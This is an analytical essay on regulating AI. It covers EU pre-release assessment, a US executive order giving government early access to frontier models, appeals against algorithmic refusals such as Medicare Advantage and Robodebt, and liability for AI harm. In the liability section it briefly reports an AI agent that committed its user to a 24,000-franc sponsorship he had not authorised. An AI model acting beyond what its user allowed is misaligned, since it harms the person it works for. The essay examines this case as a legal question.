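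Systems already on sale when the rules start can stay on sale without an assessment until their design changes significantly. If even one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A company whose hiring tool might fail an assessment therefore has a good reason to start selling it in November 2027, before the rules start. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption is temporary, and providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

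After the first assessment, a substantial modification requires a new one. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that its provider planned and documented at the first assessment are exempt. This exemption seems sensible for small adjustments, but it relies on the provider to predict how the system will change, and for a hiring tool nobody outside the company checks that prediction.

The European Commission could extend outside assessment to the other areas of Annex III without a new act of parliament. It would have to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough staff. Evidence on how well self-assessment works will be scarce for years, since providers don't have to assess their systems until the end of 2027.

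The Act also bans some systems. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to systems built for that purpose and to others that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. But no official examines image generators before release, so regulators will usually discover a violation only once the system is in use.

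### An impact assessment without a right to be heard

Some organisations that use high-risk AI must do their own assessment of its effect on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. It does not cover AI that helps run critical infrastructure. It also exempts most private employers, so a supermarket that screens job applicants with AI need not do the assessment required of a city hall using the same software.

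Suppose a city wants to use software to check claims for housing benefit. Before first using it, the city must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the software, whom the software will affect, and how it could harm them. The city must also describe how staff will supervise the software and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The provider's assessment can't supply all of this, because the provider may not know that the city has two caseworkers to review 5,000 flagged claims.

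The city sends the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale. Article 27 does not require the regulator to approve them, so the city can go ahead even if the assessment describes a serious risk. The regulator would have to use its general powers to stop the city.

Tenants have even less influence. Recital 96 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, suggests that organisations "could involve" representatives of the people affected. A recital is an explanatory note and creates no duty, so a tenants' association cannot insist on a hearing. French works councils have much more power because they can get a court to suspend a tool until the employer has consulted them. The Act itself only requires employers to inform staff and their representatives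 before using a high-risk system, though national laws like Germany's can give staff more rights.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so national authorities may examine a system more rigorously before they deploy it. The Act's duties on providers, by contrast, are the same across the EU. On this reading, a city could hold hearings and refuse to buy software that fails its own test, but a member state couldn't impose that test on everyone who sells the software. Whether the people affected are heard would still depend on the city.

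### Thirty days with the US government

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, designates "covered frontier models". The director consults White House advisers and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The decision depends on a classified benchmark of a model's advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

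A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development passes the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, so that power network operators, for example, can repair their software before attackers get a similar model. This limited release may come well before the public launch.

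Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if a review took sixty days instead of thirty.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways in which voluntary US review before release could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, the threshold could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. Companies that take part may face detailed questions about their models' design and training data. The law firm WilmerHale told clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) that they had to decide "whether, when and on what terms to participate".

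On paper, then, the order offers prior review to volunteers and no veto. The government's conduct that same month looked different.

In the second week of June, the U.S. administration barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic." The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The administration took these steps after release, so they were not prospective vetoes, but every other developer could see them.

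On 24 June, before the launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the US government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", as Stan (2026) quotes him in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Two days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release the model to a limited number of entities vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

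In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the US government was now deciding who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had previously chosen the members of Project Glasswing, its limited release of Mythos, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both partner lists now needed government approval. The White House said participation was voluntary.

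### Rules that few people have read

The administration finished its framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline, according to an official who did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). One detail came out after officials met large technology companies on 4 August. The framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models, which anyone can download and run (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026).

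The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it again, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown. The unknowns included which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Is this a veto?

OpenAI was legally free to launch GPT-5.6 to everybody. Its cooperation alone doesn't prove coercion, because it might have had its own reasons to agree. A company that ignores a security warning and then has its model used in a major cyberattack would be in serious trouble.

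Critics on the left and right think the word "voluntary" is misleading. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only." *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the order really set up involuntary preapproval and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

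The critics have the stronger argument about GPT-5.6. Whether officials held a veto depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI had just seen the government cut off access to a competitor's model. During the preview, customers could not use GPT-5.6 without official approval, so in practice officials held a veto over who received it. No public evidence shows that officials made OpenAI alter the model or that they could have blocked it permanently.

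Under the order, the developer can proceed after thirty days if officials do nothing. The practice of approving each customer also reversed this default, since a customer had no access until officials acted. A hospital that wanted to use GPT-5.6 to find security holes in its own network could have waited weeks for officials to reach its name on a list.

### What the reviewers look for

EU and American reviewers look for different failures because an EU assessment starts from a system's intended purpose, while the American review starts from what a model could do if misused.

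| Kind of failure | EU conformity assessment | US review under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Defects that tests could find | Yes, for the system's intended purpose | Only advanced cyber capabilities |
| Failures that appear only in use | In part, through the provider's monitoring plan | No |
| Later changes | Yes, if the modification is substantial | No provision for updates |
| Errors in single decisions | No | No |
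| Small harms spread over many people | In part, through checks for bias | No |
| Irreversible or very large harm | In part, mainly for safety components | Cyberattacks only |
| Harm during development or testing | Hardly, though real-world trials have their own rules | Hardly, because the model already exists |
| Loss from false refusal or delay | No | No, apart from the 30-day limit |

The unpublished American framework may go further than the order. Under the order alone, a model that was poor at hacking could escape review even if it helped someone design a dangerous virus or gave depressed teenagers bad advice. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a shift towards security and away from the safety concerns of a 2023 order, which Trump rescinded.

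The EU's conformity assessment does not apply to general-purpose models as such. The AI Act sets separate duties for their makers. Makers of the most capable models must test for serious risks and reduce them, but they do not need approval before release.

### An FDA for AI

In May 2023 Altman himself suggested to a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Supporters often call this an "FDA for AI". The comparison is attractive because the FDA can refuse to approve a drug, but it depends on some features of drugs that AI models may not share.

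Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined approval regulation for AI with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define it as a system in which a company must run a minimum of experiments on its product, and a government licence depends at least partly on the results. Such a system needs a product that the regulator can define, some agreement on what the experiments should measure, and a regulator able to refuse a licence.

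Unlike a drug, which is a particular substance at a particular dose for a particular illness, a frontier model has no fixed form. Its developer can retrain it, change its instructions or connect it to new tools, and each step may give it abilities that it lacked when the regulator reviewed it. If Mythos 5 is a powerful model and Fable 5 is its public version, for example, a regulator has to decide whether they are one product or two. Treating them as one could let the developer weaken the safeguards after approval, but treating every version as a new product could bring the regulator thousands of applications.

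Endpoints are the outcomes that a trial measures, such as whether patients are alive after five years. A cancer drug can have a few that most doctors accept. Nobody has an equivalent for a model that writes code, answers medical questions and drafts letters. Its benefits and dangers are equally hard to add up, so a regulator can't easily decide whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. Carpenter and Ezell also stress that nobody can give a sensible probability for some dangers from AI. With a new painkiller, the FDA at least knows to look for liver damage.

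Requiring drug-style approval for AI raises two further problems. First, harm from a model can spread to people who never used it, whereas most of a drug's risk falls on the person who takes it. Second, when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third puts it into a product, it is unclear who should apply for approval and who should be responsible for the result.

In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued that the FDA's veto over market entry makes companies produce evidence they would not otherwise collect. It also wanted regulators to check whether AI works, as the FDA does with drugs, as well as whether it is safe. Effectiveness is easier to assess for a hiring tool with one stated purpose than for a chatbot. An employer could check whether the people the tool recommends do better in the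 job than the people it rejects.

Approval is still possible despite these problems. The FDA gained its present powers in stages. A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but they could generally start selling it after sixty days if the agency had not objected. In 1962, Congress began to require the agency's explicit approval and evidence that the drug worked. Carpenter and Ezell expect that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could solve some of the problems they describe.

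The order shows how a regulator can get around the missing endpoint by picking one danger and ignoring the rest. Experts can test whether a model can break into a well-defended network, and a threshold on that test also settles which models need review. A licence for this danger alone seems feasible, but certifying that a general-purpose model is safe for everything people might do with it does not, at least with present methods. The order lacks the legal power to refuse release, which Congress could supply by passing a law.

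### Secrecy, large companies and delay

There is good reason to keep the benchmark secret. If the questions were public, developers could train a model to fail them, and attackers would learn which techniques worry the NSA. But this does not justify hiding the rules. Exam boards, for example, keep their questions secret but publish the syllabus and the pass mark.

In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Stan reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that officials had shown it only to selected companies and had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Secrecy also prevents anyone from studying whether the reviews work. Researchers could compare FDA-cleared devices with later recalls only because the FDA publishes summaries and a recall database.

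The criticism that review favours large companies has some merit even if the rules are public. If a review costs a developer $2 million in staff time, it adds 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 10% to the cost of a $20 million one. A company that already knows the officials can also prepare for their questions. Approving each customer separately favours those approved first, since a bank on the list gets a powerful tool for defending its network before its competitors do.

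Regulators could protect small developers by exempting models that pose little danger, and the White House apparently plans something like this for lower-cost open models. But cost is a poor measure of danger, because a fixed cost limit will exempt increasingly capable models if training gets cheaper. Openness is also an odd reason for leniency, since a developer can't take back a model that people have already copied. An exemption based on cyber capability would protect small developers just as well, without exempting dangerous models because they cost little to train.

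Delay matters most if a foreign competitor won't wait. Stratfor warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. A country that refuses a system may lose the benefit and still suffer the harm if a rival deploys it. However, if power companies use the thirty-day delay to repair their software, they will be safer against the cyber capabilities of every later model, including Chinese ones. This argument for delay is much weaker if the delay lasts six months or if the list of partners leaves out most power companies.

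### Constitutional limits

A president cannot create a licensing system by executive order alone. Just Security points out that mandatory preclearance would need either an existing statute, which Trump did not invoke, or a new one, and expects courts to quickly block any attempt without one. An agency that stretched an old law to cover AI would also have to satisfy the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court requires clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. So Congress would probably have to act. The Congressional Research Service mentions one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require certain AI to be evaluated before deployment.

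A US statute requiring review of AI systems before release could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which makes judges suspicious of any rule that requires official permission to publish. In the 1990s the US government required licences for exporting encryption software, including code posted online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that these rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the decision never became a firm precedent.

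Defenders of licensing can answer that a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are not speech in the way that readable code is, because nobody reads them to learn what their author thinks. Courts might give more protection to the algorithms behind a model, or to what people write with its help. Even if judges treated a model's release as speech, requiring permission in advance would not always be unlawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film. Congress could write the same safeguards into a licensing law for AI.

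The present arrangement has neither safeguard, and it may never be tested in court. A judge can rule only if somebody sues, and a developer that agrees to a voluntary request has little to sue over. The developer also has good reason to stay on good terms with the officials who will review its next model.

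## Appeals: correcting decisions one at a time

Appeals exist to correct errors in individual cases. A review before release can't find these errors because nobody has decided the cases yet. The person affected can often appeal without a lawyer, and if she succeeds, the decision may change within days.

### Five steps, and how cases get lost

To appeal a decision, a person first has to know about it. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment gets a letter, but a job applicant whom a program has ranked too low may hear nothing. In a case that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, an applicant only discovered that the company's software rejected older people when she applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview.

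A person appealing a decision needs to know the reason for it, or she can't say what is wrong with it. The Dutch government used a program called SyRI to score welfare claimants for their risk of fraud, and refused to reveal how it used their personal data. Chatham House notes that this made it extremely difficult for people to challenge their scores or the investigations that followed.

The third step is to file in time. In a 2025 survey of nearly 4,600 privately insured Americans, only about half of those who had coverage denied appealed. Others were unsure whether they had the right to appeal or whether appealing would matter, according to the hospital association AHA's *Survey finds 1 in 5 privately insured adults reported coverage denials* (2026). AI could make this step easier, and *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) encourages patients to use it.

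Next, a reviewer with the power to change the decision has to look at it properly. A reviewer who works for the same company, sees the same computer recommendation and has five minutes for each file may just repeat the first answer.

Finally, the correction has to reach the system. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly assumes that everyone who lives with a relative has a carer at home. A patient appeals and gets her nursing care. If nobody tells the people who maintain the software, it will make the same mistake with the next patient in her situation.

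### How many errors appeals correct

The losses before the last step fit into a short formula:

share of wrong decisions corrected = share of wrong decisions appealed × share of those reversed

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and 10% of them are wrong. People appeal a tenth of the 10,000 wrong decisions, and reviewers reverse 80% of the appealed decisions. The appeals correct 800 decisions, and the other 9,200 wrong decisions stand.

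Increasing the number of appeals would help more here than improving the reviewers. If twice as many people appealed, reviewers would correct another 800 wrong decisions, whereas reversing every wrong decision that already reaches them would correct only 200 more.

The reversal rate is a poor measure of the error rate. In the example, if only people with wrong decisions appeal, 80% of appeals succeed although only 10% of decisions are wrong. If half of all decisions were wrong and people appealed a tenth of the wrong ones, the reversal rate would still be 80%. If 1,000 people with correct decisions also appealed and lost, the rate in the original example would fall to 40%, even though the number of errors had not changed.

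### Four million refusals a year

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the American public health insurance for people aged 65 and over. Its insurers require doctors to get their approval, called prior authorization, before many expensive treatments. The health policy organisation KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has the latest full figures. In 2024, insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. That comes to about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all refusals.

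The inspector general of the US health department has published separate figures for care after a hospital stay. The table combines the two sets, and its last column is the product of the two before it.

| Care requested in 2024 | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
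| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The 95% for skilled nursing is striking. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the HHS inspector general concluded that insurers had refused some patients care they needed, and was concerned about those who did not appeal. Even patients who won their appeals lost time. A refusal delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

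But insurers have reasons to reverse a refusal even if it was right. The doctor may have left out a document the first time and sent it with the appeal. If an insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an outside body with its own doctors. Losing there hurts the insurer's official quality rating, so it may prefer to reverse the refusal itself.

This outside check may explain why the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the standard refusals that people appealed in 2025, while Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, reversed 47% and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace reversed 43%. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that neither of the other two programmes automatically sends upheld refusals to an outside reviewer. The 67% covers only six insurers and leaves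 out urgent requests, so it isn't comparable with the previous year's 80.7%. The new reporting rules don't require insurers to say how many people appealed, so these figures can't fill in the formula.

The 2024 figures are compatible with an error rate anywhere from 9%, if the only wrong refusals were those that insurers later reversed, to 98%, if every refusal that nobody appealed was also wrong. Narrowing that range requires checking a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. The inspector general did so for one week in June 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, patients appealed 7.5% of refusals and won more than eight in ten appeals, so insurers reversed a little over 6% of refusals. Even if every reversal corrected a real error, appeals fixed only about half of the errors.

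Insurers object that the inspector general's 2024 data are out of date. An industry group told MedCity News (2026) that insurers have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations across all their markets. Insurers also defend prior authorization as a way to avoid unnecessary care, but appeals can't show how well it does that. Patients don't appeal approvals for treatment they didn't need, so appeals correct only wrong refusals.

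### What part the algorithms played

The best-known software in this field is nH Predict, made by naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. It estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient with similar ones. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient for whom nH Predict predicted 16.6 days in a nursing facility. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 1.4% of requests for skilled nursing in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them.

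The timing doesn't prove that the algorithm caused the rise. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide on admissions, and insurers say that only a doctor can refuse care on medical grounds. UnitedHealthcare had also tested a different model that sped up reviews and increased refusals. According to the company's minutes, refusals increased because of evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If that was right, the model made the decisions more accurate.

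The inspector general found that naviHealth handled half of all skilled nursing requests in June 2024 and refused 14% of them, while insurers refused 11% of the requests they handled themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed. These figures compare companies rather than software and people, and no published figures separate refusals that began with a computer's recommendation from the rest.

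A lawsuit may eventually fill the gap. The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that nH Predict overrode doctors. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The company denies that naviHealth makes coverage decisions. In August the two sides were still arguing over which defences UnitedHealth could raise, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026).

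Traditional Medicare now has a pilot in six states that openly uses AI to help review prior authorization requests. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports widespread delays and denials, based on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. Since officials know which requests go through the pilot, they could at least compare reversals of its denials with those elsewhere.

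Another use of AI could make appeals a worse guide to errors. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group met to explore whether machine learning could predict which refusals patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An internal email described the aim as "making the correct decision early in the process". An insurer could use such predictions to correct bad decisions before anyone suffers. It could also approve care only for the patients likely to appeal, which would reduce appeals and reversals while leaving everyone else's refusals in place. The subcommittee's documents describe meetings about the idea but no tool that did this.

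### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a system can keep running while it loses appeals. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to reclaim what it believed were welfare overpayments. The scheme relied on simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. A computer divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging her income over the whole year made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, so the system calculated a debt. People in her position then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

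People could ask the department to review a debt and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that an average could not prove what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight. He ruled the same way in several more cases that year. Each decision bound the department only in that case, and the government did not challenge them in a higher court, where a loss would have set a precedent. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so most people who received a debt letter had no way of knowing that others had won with the same argument.

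In early 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of a legal aid service. The department recalculated the debt and found that she owed nothing, so the court had no debt to rule on. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case. In November 2019, thirty-two months after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded in court that Amato's debt was invalid, and it stopped raising debts based on averages alone.

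When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he said the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, which would be about A$294 each before legal costs if divided equally among those who had paid. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and that officials had received legal advice in 2014 against averaging. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

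The first four steps of the appeals worked for the people who won them. The fifth failed because each defeat cost the government one small debt, while stopping the scheme would have cost it hundreds of millions. In the clearest example, Masterton's case, the department avoided a ruling on the method by giving her everything she was owed.

### Rights to an explanation and a second look

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract requires the automation, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises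 the automation must provide suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" is the weak point, because if a recruiter reads the software's score before rejecting an applicant, the employer can argue that a person made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

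The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies to most high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, but not to critical infrastructure. The person affected must believe that the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She is entitled only to an explanation of the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. So an applicant whose recruiter seriously considered the software's ranking may get an explanation under the AI Act but have no right under either law to have the decision reconsidered.

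Social media users have stronger rights. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post has to give reasons and say whether it used automation. All but small platforms also have to accept complaints for at least six months, and they can't use software alone to decide them. Users can take the dispute to an outside body, although its rulings don't bind the platform. Platforms also have to publish the number of complaints and reversals, along with indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. Medicare Advantage insurers don't have to publish an error rate. But platforms calculate their own error rates, so a regulator would still need to check the samples behind them.

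None of these rights obliges an organisation that reverses one decision to look for others with the same fault.

### When a reversal could stop a system

Appeals work best for errors in single decisions that the affected person notices, can explain and still has time to correct. A pattern of appeals may also expose a defect that tests missed or a fault introduced by an update. Appeals work poorly for small harms spread over many people, since few will take the time to dispute a slightly worse ranking. They also come too late to prevent irreversible harm. If a system causes harm in testing or never reaches the people it would have helped, there is usually no decision to appeal.

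One complaint sometimes ends a whole practice. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal found that a lender had refused a man credit on the basis of statistics about people of his gender, age, language and neighbourhood instead of his own record. As Chatham House recounts, the tribunal prohibited the lender from using the method. In 2020 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop using SyRI. Chatham House recommends letting groups complain about an entire system, because individual complaints deal better with serious harm to a few people than with harm to many.

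Without such an order, an insurer can still profit when it loses appeals. In 2023, Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 such stays, and patients appeal and win at the rates the inspector general found. The insurer pays for 17 stays that it should have paid for anyway. It avoids paying about $1.3 million for the other 83, less whatever it spends on other care for those patients.

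A law could require an investigation once reviewers had reversed, say, half of the appeals against one kind of decision. On its own, though, this rule would reward insurers for upholding refusals that they now reverse, because doing so could keep them below the limit.

A regulator could avoid this by checking a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If 10% of these refusals were wrong, a sample of 400 would typically put the error rate between 7% and 13%. If the rate exceeded a set limit, the organisation would have to suspend the rule or program responsible and reopen every decision it had affected, without waiting for people to ask. Reversal rates would still help the regulator decide where to look first, and naviHealth's 97% would make its skilled nursing refusals a high priority.

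## Liability: how a claim for AI harm works and where it breaks

An appeal can restore a refused treatment, but it rarely pays for what the patient lost in the meantime. To recover that loss, she has to claim damages. Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a woman to take twice the safe dose of her heart medicine, and she spends two weeks in hospital. To be compensated, she has to find somebody to sue and prove that this party was at fault or its product was defective, that the fault or defect caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss the law recognises. Then she has to collect the money.

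She gets nothing if she fails at any of these five steps. If she had an 80% chance at each, her chance of being paid would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). By the logic of Shavell's models, a company that expects to pay for only a third of the harm it does will spend too little on preventing it.

### Finding somebody to sue

At least three organisations could be responsible for the overdose: the clinic, the firm that built the chatbot, and the developer of the underlying model. Each can blame another. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a medical chatbot that a Southeast Asian firm builds on an open American model. If the chatbot gives patients false information, the local firm's liability is relatively clear, but whether the foreign developer owes them anything is legally unsettled. A patient may also have to work out which country's courts can hear the case and which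 country's law applies.

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, make the user a possible defendant too. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs. He couldn't pay, and in the end he spent nearly €4,000 to attend.

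Yao would have courts read the log of the interaction to find the point where the agent departed from the task its user had authorised. Courts already make a similar judgment about employees when they decide whether a delivery driver who hit a cyclist was still working or had gone off to visit a friend. This is a sensible way to divide blame if a complete log exists and the claimant can get it. California's AB 316 prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself just by arguing that the system acted autonomously, but it does not settle how much each company should pay.

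### Proving fault or defect

In a negligence claim, the patient must show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. Under strict product liability she only has to show that the product was defective, but that can be nearly as hard. A brake that fails plainly differs from its maker's design, but a chatbot is supposed to give different answers to different people. Even one that gives a dangerous answer once in a million may still be better than its competitors.

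A patient injured by a chatbot's answer usually has to name something the maker should have done differently. Suppose the chatbot gives ten million answers a year, one in a million puts somebody in hospital, and each injury costs $50,000, for a total of $500,000 a year. If a $200,000 filter would have prevented most of that harm, she has a good case. But the company has the failure rate, and she can't easily work it out herself. If her lawyer asks the chatbot the same question a year later, it may answer correctly, by chance or because the company has replaced the model.

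American courts let claimants demand a defendant's internal documents before trial. This helps claimants a lot, although privilege kept Workday's bias-testing data from the applicants suing it. Many European courts order much less disclosure.

### Proving causation

The patient must then show that the bad answer caused her injury and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. Yao points out that a developer can't predict which false statement its model will produce in reply to a new question. Some scholars answer that courts should ask only whether such errors are foreseeable as a class, which they obviously are. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care but thinks it doesn't settle how to divide blame between user and developer.

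Causation is even harder to prove when another person's decision comes between the chatbot and the harm. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked a federal court to throw out the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

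When harm is spread over many people, there may be no individual who can prove causation. Suppose a hiring tool cuts older applicants' chance of an interview from 10% to 8%. Among 1,000 older applicants, 20 lose an interview they would otherwise have had. But 920 get no interview, and no one can tell which 20 the tool harmed. Each has about a 2% chance of being a victim, far below the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts normally require. American discrimination law avoids this problem by letting applicants rely on group statistics, which is one reason Workday is trying so hard to break up the group.

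A simpler problem is that some losses are too small to sue over individually. If a faulty billing agent overcharges 200,000 customers by $15 each, it takes $3 million in total, but no customer will hire a lawyer over $15. They need to bring a class action or have a public authority sue for them.

### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes several of these steps easier. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A chatbot on sale before then stays under the old rules, which left lawyers arguing over whether software was a product.

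The new directive imposes strict liability for defective products and counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in it.

The directive also deals with long supply chains. The overdosed patient could sue the chatbot's maker and, if the model was a defective component, the model's developer. If the maker is outside the EU, she can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. If several companies are liable for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide it among themselves. The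 clinic only used the product, so she would have to sue it under national law.

Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. In some situations, it must also presume that part of the claimant's case is true unless the defendant proves otherwise.

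| What the situation is | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose the evidence required | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

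The last presumption could matter most for AI, though judges will have to decide what counts as "likely". The second presumption shows how rules before release can help claimants after harm. If a high-risk system breaches a safety requirement of the EU AI Act, an injured person can use the breach to establish a defect. But for most high-risk systems, those requirements don't start until December 2027, so for a year claimants will have fewer requirements to rely on.

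Makers can usually escape liability if the defect arose only after they put the product on the market. Under the new rules, they can't use this defence for defects caused by software updates under their control, or by their failure to supply an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A maker therefore stays responsible for many later changes that a pre-release review would miss.

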